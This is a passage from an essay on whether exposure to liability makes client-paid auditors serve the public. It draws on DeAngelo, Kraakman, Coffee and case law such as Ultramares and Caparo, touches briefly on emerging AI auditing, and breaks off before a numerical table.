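# Paid auditors with money at risk: does liability make third-party auditors serve the public?

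## What is an at-risk auditor, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In a third-party audit, an outsider examines an organisation and reports on it to other people. The auditor is neither the organisation itself nor one of the parties who deal with it, such as a customer or a lender. Third-party auditors check company accounts, certify that factories follow quality standards and inspect food suppliers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing broadly enough to cover all of this work. Under its definition, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and on that evidence assures others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards.

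The most familiar case is the audit of a company's accounts. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) notes that the stated purpose of such an audit is to give confidence that the financial statements are fair in all material respects, where "material" means large enough to matter to someone making a decision. Shareholders, lenders and regulators use the auditor's report because they cannot inspect the books themselves. Other people depend on audits they never read, as a passenger in a lift relies on the inspector who certified it.

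### Why the company pays

The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement called auditee-pays. One reason is that the company controls access to its records, so an auditor can hardly begin without its cooperation. Another is that the benefits of an audit are spread across many investors. Each would gain a little from it but would rather let another investor pay, since a published report is free to read.

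The company, however, often gains enough to bear the whole cost. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, summarise an argument that managers buy audits because investors cannot tell honest managers from dishonest ones. Paying a credible auditor lets honest managers signal that they have nothing to hide. An audit also makes it harder for them to conceal self-serving decisions later, and investors will offer better terms to managers who accept this limit.

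Clients pay their auditors in many fields besides accounting, and the payment doesn't by itself show that anything is improper. Certification bodies get their income from the firms they certify. ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian body that accredits certifiers, treats this income as a potential threat to impartiality under the international standard for certifying management systems, and separately considers certifiers that have few clients or depend on one important client. Organisations that assess AI systems are funded by both philanthropy and AI developers, according to Brundage and colleagues.

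### The conflict

Under auditee-pays, the auditor's customer and the auditor's readers want different things. Readers want to hear about every serious problem, but the client's managers may prefer to keep some problems out of the report. Those managers, or the board above them, decide whether to hire the same auditor next year.

In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo offered an explanation, which Simunic and Stein set out in steps, of why keeping a client is worth money to an auditor. An auditor new to a client has to learn its systems, so the first year costs more than later ones. Firms competing for the contract know their costs will fall, so they bid below the first year's cost to win it. The winner recovers the difference by charging somewhat more than cost in later years. DeAngelo called these later surpluses "client-specific quasi-rents", meaning profits that exist only as long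 as the client stays.

For example, suppose an audit costs the firm $120,000 in the first year and $80,000 in each of the next two, including a normal profit. The firm bids $80,000 for the first year and charges $100,000 for each of the others, so over three years it earns $280,000 and just covers its costs. But if the client leaves after one year, the firm loses $40,000. The client's managers know this, and can raise the possibility of changing auditors during a disagreement about the accounts.

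Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded by the argument, which they called mechanistic, and pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. But the conflict of interest doesn't depend on a learning curve, because any profitable client is worth keeping. Clients can also withdraw access as well as fees. Brundage and colleagues observe that assessors of AI systems need developers' cooperation to get access to future models, which gives even an unpaid assessor a reason to soften its conclusions.

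An auditor can be lenient without taking a bribe or lying, and may believe it is being fair. It can agree to a narrow scope that happens to leave out the worst risk, accept an explanation it could have tested, or choose milder wording. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors competing for contracts from the companies they evaluate can be biased, consciously or unconsciously, toward results that please the client.

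### The central claim

An at-risk auditor is paid for its work but also stands to lose money if it misses or conceals a failure. This is an alternative to having someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor. The argument is that payment by the client need not corrupt the audit if the auditor expects to lose more from a missed failure than it gains from leniency, after allowing for the chance that the failure is never discovered. The idea belongs to a wider theory of gatekeepers, private parties whose approval a company needs and who can stop misconduct by withholding it. Langenbucher (2026) explains in *AI Gatekeepers* that gatekeepers usually have less to gain from a client's misconduct than the client does, and more to lose. For example, a manager who hides a loss may save a career and a large bonus, while the auditor who lets it pass keeps only one fee.

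Being at risk is a matter of degree. Nearly all auditors can be sued, but few would have to pay for all the harm that followed from a bad report. The potential loss must be large enough and likely enough to change what the auditor does.

### Finding a problem and reporting it

An auditor can fail its readers by overlooking a problem or by keeping quiet about one. DeAngelo built both failures into what Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list as one of the two most cited definitions of audit quality: the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. (The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, is "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which is harder to take apart.) Applied to audits of every kind, DeAngelo's definition makes audit quality the chance that an auditor both finds a serious problem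 and reports it:

audit quality = P(finds the problem) × P(reports it, having found it)

A skilled but timid firm might find 80 per cent of serious problems and report half of those it finds. A braver but less thorough firm might find 50 per cent and report 80 per cent of them. Both have an audit quality of 40 per cent, and a reader of their reports could not tell them apart. But the timid firm would improve if it cared less about keeping clients, while the other needs more staff, more time or better methods.

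Finding problems depends on effort, skill and access. Reporting them depends on independence, which means the auditor is both willing and free to report what it finds, whatever the client wants. An auditor may be willing to publish a damaging finding but have signed a contract that gives the client control over publication. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

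Financial exposure probably has its most direct effect on an auditor's willingness to report problems. An auditor that stays silent about a serious problem is gambling that nobody else will discover it, and larger damages make that a worse gamble. The effect on whether auditors find problems in the first place is less certain. DeAngelo argued that an auditor's profits from its other clients serve as a kind of bond for good behaviour, but Simunic and Stein complained that the link between the size of the bond and the probability of discovering a breach was "very vague". A bond gives an auditor a reason not to cheat, but auditors usually miss problems for other reasons.

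An at-risk auditor's incentives depend on what triggers the loss. If it pays only when it knew of a problem and hid it, its safest course may be not to look very hard. If it also pays for problems it should have found, it has a reason to run more tests, and over time it may invest in expertise. *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality*, a study of the auditors of US securities brokers, treats competence as something that audit firms develop in response to client demand and the risks of litigation and lost reputation.

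However, putting an auditor's money at risk doesn't help it find problems it has no means of detecting. Langenbucher describes an "expectations gap" in financial audit. The public may expect auditors to detect any error in the accounts, but auditors have neither the contractual mandate nor the investigative powers to do so. Making an auditor pay for missing errors it couldn't have found may compensate a victim, but it is a poor way to improve the audit.

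DeAngelo's definition also leaves out false alarms. An auditor that warned of serious problems at every client would score perfectly on the formula above but be useless. Most forms of exposure penalize only missed problems, so an auditor with a great deal to lose might protect itself by attaching warnings to sound companies. One of the few things that discourage this is the client's displeasure, which is also a danger to independence. Doxey and colleagues, who find little agreement on what audit quality means, propose an "accuracy-centric" definition drawn from the stated purpose of an audit. Such a definition would also count unfounded warnings as errors.

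### Ways to put an auditor's money at risk

An auditor can be exposed to financial loss in at least five ways:

- Damages to the client: after the accounting fraud at the payments company Wirecard, German legislators raised the cap on what an auditor can owe the company that hired it, and removed the cap for gross negligence.
- Damages to third parties: a bank lends money on the strength of audited accounts, the accounts turn out to be false, and the bank sues the auditor.
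- Regulatory fines: a supervisor fines an audit firm for approving accounts without confirming that the client's cash existed.
- Forfeited fees or bonds: an inspector deposits a sum before starting work and loses it if a second measurement contradicts the inspector's report.
- Underwriting the client's losses: a company inspects a factory's boiler, insures it, and pays for the damage if it explodes.

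These arrangements differ in what must be shown before the auditor pays and in who can bring a claim. An auditor that has insured its client pays when the covered loss happens, even if no one can show that the inspection was poor. Under the other arrangements, someone has to show at least that the auditor's report was wrong, and often that the auditor was careless. A client can agree in advance to limit what its auditor owes it, and managers who wanted a problem hidden are reluctant to sue the firm that helped hide it. People outside the contract have not agreed to such limits, and Langenbucher notes that they can be more willing to sue than a client whose auditor was its accomplice.

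### Reputation is a different kind of risk

An auditor caught approving false accounts may also lose business. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest audit firms, did not survive the scandal over its client Enron. DeAngelo likened this risk to a bond. A firm that cheats to please one client puts its profits from all the others at stake, so large firms should be harder to corrupt than small ones.

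Some evidence suggests that a big client's fees do not simply buy a lenient report. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of US audit firms' local offices, found that among companies showing signs of distress, larger clients were more likely than smaller ones to receive a going-concern opinion, an auditor's published warning that a company may not survive the next year. In a broader sample, larger clients also had smaller accounting accruals, the estimated items that give managers room to adjust their profits. The study attributes this pattern to auditors' wish to protect their reputations. That may be right, but the failures of large companies also tend to bring larger lawsuits, so auditors who mainly feared damages would behave the same way.

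Unlike the five kinds of exposure above, reputational loss involves no payment owed to anyone. The auditor loses money only if future customers notice the failure and go elsewhere. Under auditee-pays, those customers are companies awaiting an audit, and a reputation for being accommodating may attract some of them. Langenbucher gives further reasons from the gatekeeper literature to doubt that reputation disciplines auditors. Outsiders often cannot tell afterwards that a gatekeeper failed. One client's fees can be worth more to a firm than its wider reputation, and a firm or partner close to closing or retiring has little future business to protect.

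Some companies hire auditors that have no reputation to lose. *The Quality of Audit Firms Entering the Public Company Audit Market* (2024) identified 388 firms that began auditing US public companies between 2004 and 2017 without having done such work before. Compared with several control groups, they charged less and put in less effort. Their clients' accounts were more likely to contain misstatements, and the US audit regulator found more deficiencies in their work. Clients were also more likely to dismiss them later, so the poor quality did not go entirely unnoticed. The study did not determine whether the newcomers were less independent or just less able. The difference matters because a larger financial penalty would be a better remedy for weak independence than for inexperience.

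The same uncertainties are about to arise in AI. Six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed under a voluntary accord with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that those auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Some of the firms now offering to check AI systems are specialist newcomers, which, according to Langenbucher, do not yet have reputations to lose, as established auditors do.

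## How is the threat of paying damages supposed to keep a paid auditor honest?

The threat of damages has to influence both how hard an auditor looks for problems and whether it reports the ones it finds. A threat large enough to make an auditor report problems can still be far too small to make it look for them.

### The decision to report

In DeAngelo's 1981 model, an auditor that has found a breach in a client's records may lose future profits from that client if it reports the breach, or from its other clients if it hides the breach and the truth comes out. According to a summary of the paper on SciSpace, a research index, audit quality therefore depends on the size of the firm, even when large and small firms start with the same technology.

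Suppose that an auditor expects future fees worth $20 million, after costs, from a client with a serious problem. If it reports the problem, it will lose the client half the time. If it keeps quiet, it will keep the client. Honesty therefore costs it $10 million on average, and leniency gains it the same amount. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that the cover-up comes to light and that someone traces it to the auditor. Hiding the problem is a losing bet only if 10 per cent of the penalty is more than $10 million, so the penalty must exceed $100 million. In general:

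smallest penalty that deters = (added chance of losing the client × value of the client) ÷ chance of exposure

The result is very sensitive to the chance of exposure:

| Chance of exposure | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million |
| 10% | $100 million |
| 5% | $200 million |
| 1% | $1 billion |

The calculation assumes an auditor that responds only to money, but many auditors would report the problem anyway because they think it is their job. It also leaves out lost fees and delay. Exposure would probably end the relationship with the client, and the loss of those fees lowers the threshold in the example from $100 million to $80 million. But if the auditor pays ten years later and discounts future losses at 8 per cent a year, a $100 million penalty is equivalent to only about $46 million today, and the original threshold rises to $216 million.

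The penalty can also include business lost with other clients, and larger firms have more of it to lose. Suppose every client is worth $20 million. A firm with three clients has only $40 million at stake with the other two, so even losing both would not deter it from hiding the problem unless it also faced at least $60 million in damages. A firm with 101 clients has $2 billion at stake with the other 100. If exposure drove away one in twenty of them, the firm would lose $100 million without anyone suing it.

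### Why threaten the auditor as well as the client?

DeAngelo sought to explain why some auditors are better than others. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, in *Gatekeepers* (1986), asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor benefit most from it, but might be able to prevent it. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire immigrants without legal status.

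Punishing a gatekeeper can make sense even when the culprit is available, because the gatekeeper gains little from the misconduct and a smaller penalty can deter it. Suppose the chief executive in the example would keep $50 million in salary and shares by hiding the problem. With the same 10 per cent chance of exposure, a fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter the executive, and hardly anyone could pay that. The auditor's threshold is $100 million, and an audit firm is more likely to have the money. Prison is a heavier threat than a fine, but an executive who faces ruin if the truth comes out now may still hide it and hope it never does.

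A gatekeeper can also stop the misconduct just by refusing its approval, without proving anything or punishing anyone. Langenbucher notes that this power is greatest when the law requires the approval, because the client can't go without it. But the client may still find another auditor who will sign. The honest auditor then loses the fee and the misconduct goes ahead, so the replacement has to face the threat of damages too.

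Kraakman's theory best fits a gatekeeper who already knows what the client is doing. An auditor often doesn't know, and decides how much work to put into finding out.

### The decision to look

An auditor that spends more on testing misses fewer problems and so expects to pay less in damages. If it cares only about its own costs, it will choose the level of effort that minimises their total:

c(e) + q·s·(1 − p(e))·D

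Here e is the auditor's effort and c(e) is what that effort costs. The client has a serious defect with probability q, and the auditor finds it with probability p(e), which rises with effort. If the auditor misses the defect, s is the probability that the failure comes to light and someone traces it to the audit, in which case the auditor pays damages D. The formula assumes strict liability, under which the auditor pays in that case however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it could avoid paying by taking enough care.

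The auditor goes on testing until another dollar of work saves less than a dollar in expected damages. With a dash for the rate at which a quantity changes as effort rises, it stops where:

c′(e) = q·s·p′(e)·D

Now let H be the harm that a missed defect does to everyone. The best level of effort for society minimises the cost of the audit plus the expected harm, c(e) + q·(1 − p(e))·H, so society would want the auditor to stop where:

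c′(e) = q·p′(e)·H

The two conditions are the same except that the auditor's has s·D in place of H. The auditor therefore makes the socially best effort only if s·D = H. Ordinary compensation sets D equal to H, because it is meant to restore what the victim lost. That gives the right incentive only if every miss leads to a successful claim. If only one miss in ten does, the auditor behaves as though the harm were a tenth of its real size.

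To see how much this matters, suppose that 5 per cent of clients have a defect, that a missed defect does $1 billion of harm, and that each extra $1 million of audit work halves the remaining chance of a miss. If the auditor owes full compensation for every miss that someone traces to it, it will choose as follows:

| Chance of tracing a miss | Spending on the audit | Chance of missing a defect | Average harm per audit |
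|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.1 million | 3% | $1.4 million |
| 50% | $4.1 million | 6% | $2.9 million |
| 10% | $1.8 million | 29% | $14.4 million |
| 2% | nothing | 100% | $50 million |

The top row shows the best outcome for society. When the chance of tracing a miss falls to 10 per cent, the auditor spends $3.3 million less on its work and the average harm rises by $13 million. At 2 per cent, damages give it no reason to test anything. Real auditors would still do some work, because professional standards require a minimum. But a firm that has met the minimum needs some other reason to do more, since those standards "set a floor, not a ceiling" (Pritchard, 2005, *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability*).

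In this example, when one miss in ten leads to a claim, damages would have to be $10 billion, ten times the harm, to restore the best level of effort. A threat of $100 million was enough to stop the auditor from hiding a problem it had found, but under that threat the auditor in the table would again spend nothing on testing. It would gain nothing by finding a defect, because missing one would cost it $10 million on average in damages and reporting one would cost it $10 million on average in lost fees.

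When the auditee pays, the auditor therefore has less incentive to look for problems as well as to report them, because each discovery puts its fees at risk. To make up for this, s·D has to equal the harm plus the fees the auditor expects to lose by reporting. If the harm is $1 billion, this raises the necessary damages only from $10 billion to $10.1 billion, but the increase is proportionally large when the harm is about the same size as the fees.

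Multiplying damages can lead auditors to do too much work. Suppose a legislature sets damages at ten times the harm because it believes that one miss in ten leads to a claim, when half of them do. The auditor will spend $7.4 million, $2.3 million more than the work is worth. Langenbucher lists inefficient overinvestment in compliance among the usual objections to heavy gatekeeper liability. Pritchard quotes William McDonough, who chaired the US audit regulator in 2005, complaining that some auditors were protecting themselves from lawsuits with "objectively" excessive work. It is hard to tell how common this was, because the new regulations of the period also required more work, and McDonough's agency enforced them.

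### What has to be true for the threat to work

The argument depends on four conditions:

- Failures become visible.
- People can trace them to the audit.
- The auditor can pay.
- The loss reaches the people who make the decisions.

Many audit failures never come to light because the client successfully hides its misconduct. A company that conceals a bad year may have a good one next, quietly repair its accounts and never default on a loan. Its auditor did as poor a job as the auditor of a company that collapsed, but nobody investigates. Outsiders also can't easily judge the audit itself, which Pritchard calls "largely a black box", because they can't see which procedures the team followed or how hard it worked. Auditors therefore usually pay damages only after a disaster, and an auditor who expects the client to recover has little to fear from liability.

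When a disaster does happen, someone still has to trace it to a fault in the audit. In the 1980s, US taxpayers rescued the failed bank Continental Illinois with about $2 billion. Investors sued the bank's auditor, Ernst & Whinney, for fraud, and alleged that the bank should have set aside at least $600 million more for bad loans. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*, the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook (1990) upheld the dismissal of their claim because they had not given one concrete example of a loan that the auditor should have caught. Whenever a bank writes off a loan, he noted, someone can say that it should have done so sooner. The investors may have been right about the reserves, but a large loss is not by itself proof of a bad audit.

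Careful auditors can also end up paying, either because a court errs or because they settle to avoid further litigation. *Why Do Auditors Fail?* (Coffee 2019) describes the securities litigation over the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, in which the audit firm PwC paid $50 million to avoid an appeal after the trial court had dismissed the claims against it. If careful auditors face such payments as often as careless ones, the payments do not improve audits, because they add the same amount to an auditor's costs however much testing it does. Pritchard points out that shareholders end up paying for such transfers through higher audit fees, with the costs of litigation on top.

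But some claims do succeed. Coffee reports that a US court in 2018 ordered PwC to pay $625.3 million for failing to detect a $2.3 billion fraud at Colonial Bank in Alabama. On the theory above, damages should exceed the harm to make up for the failures that nobody traces. This award was about 27 per cent of the size of the fraud, though a fraud's size isn't the same as the harm it does.

Even an audit firm with billions in revenue may be unable to pay such sums, and damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it any further.

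The partner in charge of a client can also gain by hiding a problem when the firm as a whole would lose, because the partners share the penalty. Suppose 200 partners split the $100 million penalty from the reporting example equally. Each would pay $500,000 if the problem were exposed, so with a 10 per cent chance of exposure, each partner's expected loss is $50,000. The partner in charge could easily earn more than that by keeping the client.

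Firms can reduce this conflict. According to Langenbucher, Kraakman holds that large firms are harder to corrupt because their partners share income and liability and the firms have internal controls. The partners who don't work for the client would pay most of the damages and receive little of the benefit, so they have good reason to check on the one who does. They can require a second partner to review the audit, or make a partner's pay depend less on keeping one client. Making the firm owe damages is useful largely because it gives the firm a reason to set up such controls, so its usefulness depends largely on whether the controls work.

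Pritchard doubts that the threat influences individual auditors' judgment. Members of an audit team work closely with the client's managers and come to identify with them, which makes the team vulnerable to errors of judgment that are very hard to correct. A partner who sincerely believes a manager's explanation isn't weighing the fee against the risk of damages. Pritchard concludes that punishing firms for mistakes they can't realistically overcome transfers a great deal of money without improving audits. This seems too pessimistic about what a firm can do. Even if it can't talk its staff out of a bias, it can have the audit reviewed by people who have never met the client, and the prospect of damages makes that expense easier to justify.

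### Would reputation be enough?

If the fear of losing other clients already keeps auditors honest, damages may be unnecessary. Easterbrook gave the best-known statement of this view in the Continental Illinois case, in a passage that Pritchard reproduces. The investors had not alleged that Ernst & Whinney stood to gain anything from a fraud. Easterbrook wrote that an accountant's greatest asset is "its reputation for honesty", and that the fees for two years' audits could not approach what the firm would lose if people thought it would cover up for a client. He reasoned that it would have been "irrational" for any of the partners to join in a fraud, because they would have borne a large part of the loss and shared none of the gain.

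Easterbrook was deciding whether the investors had given any reason to suspect the auditor of fraud, and the absence of a motive was a fair point against them. But his argument is incomplete as a general account of auditors' incentives, because he compared the size of the fees with the size of the loss and said nothing about how likely the loss was. In the reporting example, leniency gains the auditor $10 million. If exposure would cost it $90 million in lost business but the chance of exposure is only 10 per cent, the expected loss is $9 million, so hiding the problem can still be rational.

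Easterbrook relied on the threat of damages as well as on reputation. He acknowledged that the interests of the partners on the Continental audits might differ from the firm's, but answered that "imposing large damages on the partnership" would end even the most promising career. This assumes that someone can sue the firm and win. If judges dismissed every suit on the ground that auditors have too much to lose to be dishonest, auditors would no longer face damages and would have less reason to be honest.

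John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, has spent much of his career studying why gatekeepers fail despite their reputations. He accepts that auditors pledge their reputations to assure investors, but writes in his 2019 paper that the supposedly irrational behaviour of putting those reputations at risk "appears increasingly common". He traces the problem to the auditee paying for the audit, since the managers who hire the auditor may prefer a deferential and perfunctory one. If so, auditors can compete only on price and have little reason to invest in new technology or expensive staff.

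Coffee's argument goes further than a reply to Easterbrook, who asked only whether an auditor would knowingly join a fraud. An auditor that cuts costs in the way Coffee describes can find less without joining a fraud, and its reputation among the managers who hire it may not suffer.

Coffee groups the common explanations for auditors' failures under four headings, one of which is consulting. An audit firm may sell audits cheaply to gain access to the client's managers and then sell them more profitable advice. In an interview with Multinational Monitor (2002), Coffee said that an auditor once had to be irrational to risk its reputation for a client that brought in less than one per cent of its revenue, but that consulting had made the temptation much greater. In the reporting example, if consulting raises the value of the client from $20 million to $100 million, the penalty needed to deter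 a cover-up rises from $100 million to $500 million.

The lack of competition is another possible explanation. Four firms dominate the audits of large companies, and Coffee suggests that they may have less need to excel at detecting fraud and more reason to accommodate managers, as long as they avoid a major scandal. Even a firm caught in a scandal may keep most of its clients, because a large company that wants to leave has only three others to choose from. But fierce competition could also weaken a firm's incentive to protect its reputation, because it would reduce the extra profit that makes a reputation worth protecting.

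Another explanation is that investors may rely less on audited accounts than they used to, while executives whose pay depends on the share price push auditors harder to accept the earnings they want. In a minority of cases, the audit firm or the partner in charge seems to have taken part in the fraud, perhaps because earlier scandals had already ruined the firm's reputation. Damages might still deter a firm with no reputation left to lose, provided it has assets.

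Coffee takes no position on which explanation is right and thinks each may be partly true. To show that the problem is widespread, he cites the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, whose members found deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2017, down from 47 per cent in 2014. A deficiency means that the auditor did not do some of the work properly, but the client's accounts may still have been correct. The figure is therefore better evidence of too little effort than of cover-ups. Other certifiers fall short of the theory too. *Intermediaries Revisited* points to repeated allegations of laxity, self-dealing and collusion against even the most established ones, although allegations are weaker evidence than inspections.

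Reputation and damages can work together, since an auditor deciding whether to hide a problem will add the two possible losses. A lawsuit can also strengthen the effect of reputation by revealing evidence about an audit that clients and investors would never otherwise see. Pritchard identifies reputation, regulation and litigation as incentives for good audits, but argues that litigation may be the weakest and that the risk of billion-dollar judgments could undermine the other two. In his view, the US reforms of 2002 had strengthened regulation so much that further lawsuits would add little.

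Coffee worries most about the years before those reforms. In *Understanding Enron*, he argues that during the 1990s auditors' expected cost of being sued for going along with managers' misbehaviour fell, the expected benefits of going along rose, and more companies had to restate their earnings. We would expect more restatements if auditors weigh those costs against those benefits, but we would also expect them if only one of the two had changed. The rise in restatements therefore can't show how much was due to weaker liability and how much to the greater benefits of going along.

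## Who can make an auditor pay, and for what kind of mistake?

How much an auditor can expect to lose depends on who can sue it and what they have to prove. In the United States, England and Germany, the client can sue over a careless audit, but outsiders who relied on the audit usually have to prove something worse. The client, which chose the auditor, can therefore sue more easily than the people the audit is supposed to protect.

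### The client's claim

A client can sue its auditor for breach of contract. An auditor that accepts the work must do it with the care of a competent professional, and must compensate the client for losses that a careless audit causes. If a cashier steals for three years and a careful auditor would have noticed in the first year, the company can sue for what it lost afterwards.

An auditor faces more danger from a company's claim when the company collapses and an outsider, rather than its managers, decides whether to sue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the US agency that insures bank deposits, won a $625.3 million award against PwC as receiver for the failed Colonial Bank. Even then, an auditor can argue that the company took part in the fraud and that one wrongdoer shouldn't recover money from another.

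Since 2008, British companies have been able to limit what their auditors owe them, according to *Auditor liability*, a study guide from ACCA, a professional body for accountants. Shareholders must approve the limit every year, and a judge can reject it if it isn't fair and reasonable. The guide raises the question of why shareholders would agree, since they would be giving up money they might need later.

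In Germany, section 323 of the Commercial Code limits auditors' liability. The reform that followed the Wirecard scandal raised the limit from €4 million to €16 million for auditors of listed companies, and removed it for gross negligence. For ordinary negligence, the new limit is still less than 1 per cent of the €1.9 billion missing from Wirecard's accounts. Langenbucher points out that the reform did not give investors a claim of their own. They have to rely on general tort law, under which an auditor owes a duty of care only to those it contracts with directly, so they usually need evidence of something close to deliberate wrongdoing. German scholars disagree about whether the higher limits will deter careless audits.

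### Outsiders who relied on the audit

The leading American case on outsiders' claims against auditors concerned Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that borrowed heavily to finance its trade. In February 1924 its auditors, Touche, Niven & Co., certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. The auditors supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders and others. A finance company called Ultramares insisted on seeing a certified balance sheet before it would lend. It received one of the copies, lent to Stern, and lost money when Stern went bankrupt in January 1925.

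The auditors had missed a crude fraud. After a junior auditor had totalled the money that customers owed Stern, a Stern employee wrote in another $706,843 of invented sales. The junior included the entry, supposing that someone would check it later, but apparently nobody did. The 17 invoices behind it had no shipping numbers or customers' order numbers. The auditors did find that Stern had overstated its inventory by $303,863, most of the $347,219 it reported, and that it had pledged the same customer debts to as many as four banks at once, but they accepted the explanations they were given. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for negligence.

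In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) wrote for New York's highest court that the jury could find the audit negligent, but he denied Ultramares damages for that negligence. The auditors owed a duty of care to Stern, which had hired them, but not to everyone who might read the certificate. Otherwise, he wrote, a single blunder could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

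Cardozo contrasted this with an earlier case, in which a bean seller had asked public weighers to certify a shipment's weight for a particular buyer. They overstated the weight and had to repay what the buyer had overpaid. The weighers knew who would use their certificate and for what, whereas Stern's auditors did not know that Ultramares might lend to Stern. If accountants owed care to every reader, Cardozo added, so would lawyers who certify that a city's bonds are valid. He thought only legislators should make so large a change.

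Cardozo also objected that investors might hold auditors to a stricter standard than clients do. An auditor that works only for an apparently honest client can reasonably accept a plausible explanation, but one that also owes a duty to investors might have to be suspicious of the client itself. For anyone who wants auditors to serve the public, this is a reason to extend liability to investors.

Ultramares did win a new trial on its fraud claim. The auditors had certified, as a fact within their own knowledge, that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books. A jury might decide that they had never checked, and pretending to know something is a kind of fraud even if the speaker believes it. Gross negligence can also be evidence that an auditor did not genuinely believe its own report. Cardozo's rule therefore protects outsiders from auditors that lie or hardly look, but not from those that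 do honest, mediocre work. It gives auditors much more incentive to report a problem than to look for one.

English judges also limit outsiders' claims, but with a more flexible test. Caparo Industries bought shares in a company called Fidelity, then alleged that the accounts had overvalued it and that the auditors, Touche Ross, had been negligent. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords rejected the claim. It held that the purpose of audited accounts is to help existing shareholders exercise their rights as a group, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. Under the resulting test, as ACCA describes it, an auditor owes an outsider a duty of care if the loss was reasonably foreseeable, the relationship between them was close enough, and it is "fair, just and reasonable" to impose liability.

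A bank that the auditor knows about can pass this test. In a 2002 case, the Royal Bank of Scotland said it had lost more than £13 million on overdrafts to an insolvent company, APC. APC's auditors, Bannerman Johnstone Maclay, would have seen from the overdraft agreement that the bank required audited accounts every year. The judge held that they owed the bank a duty of care, partly because they had not disclaimed one. British audit firms responded by adding disclaimers to their reports. According to ACCA, critics argue that these disclaimers reduce the pressure to do good work. The disclaimers also go further than Cardozo's argument about indeterminate classes can justify, because they cover even a single known lender.

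### Investors under US securities law

Congress gave investors broader rights soon after *Ultramares*. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to the registration statement, which a company files when it offers securities to the public. If the audited accounts in it contain a material error, people who bought the securities can sue the auditor without proving that it was careless. To avoid liability, the auditor must prove that it was not negligent, meaning that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the accounts. The company that issued the securities does not have this defence.

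The drafters considered making everyone involved strictly liable. According to Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers* (2001), they dropped this idea because of intense opposition, particularly from the underwriters who sell new securities, and added the defence as a compromise. The US securities regulator later listed circumstances that bear on whether an investigation was reasonable, such as the type of firm and how sophisticated the defendant is. Partnoy knew of no court that had dismissed a Section 11 claim based on that list.

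Most investors buy their shares from other investors long after the original offering and rely on the company's annual accounts, so they usually have to sue under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that carelessness isn't enough for such a claim. The investor must show that the auditor meant to deceive or, in most courts, that it was reckless. For an ordinary annual audit, federal law is therefore close to Cardozo's rule. Langenbucher concludes that US courts have been only marginally more willing than German ones to hold auditors accountable.

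An auditor that loses a lawsuit may also have to pay other wrongdoers' share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, which ACCA says British courts apply, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer. After a bankruptcy, the auditor is often the only one with money. US securities law has relaxed this rule since 1995 for auditors that didn't knowingly break the law.

### Negligence or strict liability?

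In the earlier example of an auditor deciding how much to test, the best amount to spend was $5.1 million. A strictly liable auditor will spend that much if someone traces every miss to it. It will also pay an average of $1.4 million per audit for the defects it still misses, so it has to charge more than $6.5 million. Under a negligence rule that requires $5.1 million of work, an auditor does the same work but owes nothing for the defects it misses, so the victims bear those losses.

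When some misses go untraced, the negligence rule can produce better audits than strict liability. If people trace only half the misses, a strictly liable auditor spends $4.1 million on its work, while an auditor under negligence still spends $5.1 million. If it spent less, it would be liable for every traced miss, and its work and damages together would cost at least $5.6 million. The auditor gains by ignoring the standard only if the chance of tracing a miss falls below about 37 per cent.

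But this result assumes that a court knows how much work is right and can tell whether the auditor did it well. Judges and juries can see checklists, memos and sample sizes, but they can't easily see whether an auditor was alert. A firm that fears a negligence claim may therefore put its effort into work that looks good in the file. According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017), one recognised flaw is that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent their clients' wrongdoing.

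Stern's auditors said in their defense that they had followed the practice of testing a sample and had examined about 200 invoices, but they didn't claim that these included any of the 17 false ones. Cardozo thought that sampling was probably good enough for properly recorded sales, but it was useless for an entry that someone had added at the end, because nobody had checked whether the sales behind it existed.

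Courts can also be too harsh. Cardozo warned about the wisdom "that is born after the event". Similarly, Kadous (2000), in *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, found experimental evidence that the severity of the consequences could affect the standard of care to which jurors held an auditor. If juries infer carelessness from large losses, better work gives auditors less protection when they have the most to lose.

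A numerical example in Yu (2006), in *Credibility of Financial Reporting and Auditor Independence Under Alternative Legal Systems*, helps to show how much the accuracy of courts matters. A client's project has failed and its manager has hidden the failure. An auditor that makes little effort misses it 70 per cent of the time, and one that works hard misses it 30 per cent of the time. If a miss leads to a lawsuit under negligence, the court holds the first auditor liable 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. Under strict liability, both always pay. If every miss leads to a lawsuit, their chances of paying are as follows:

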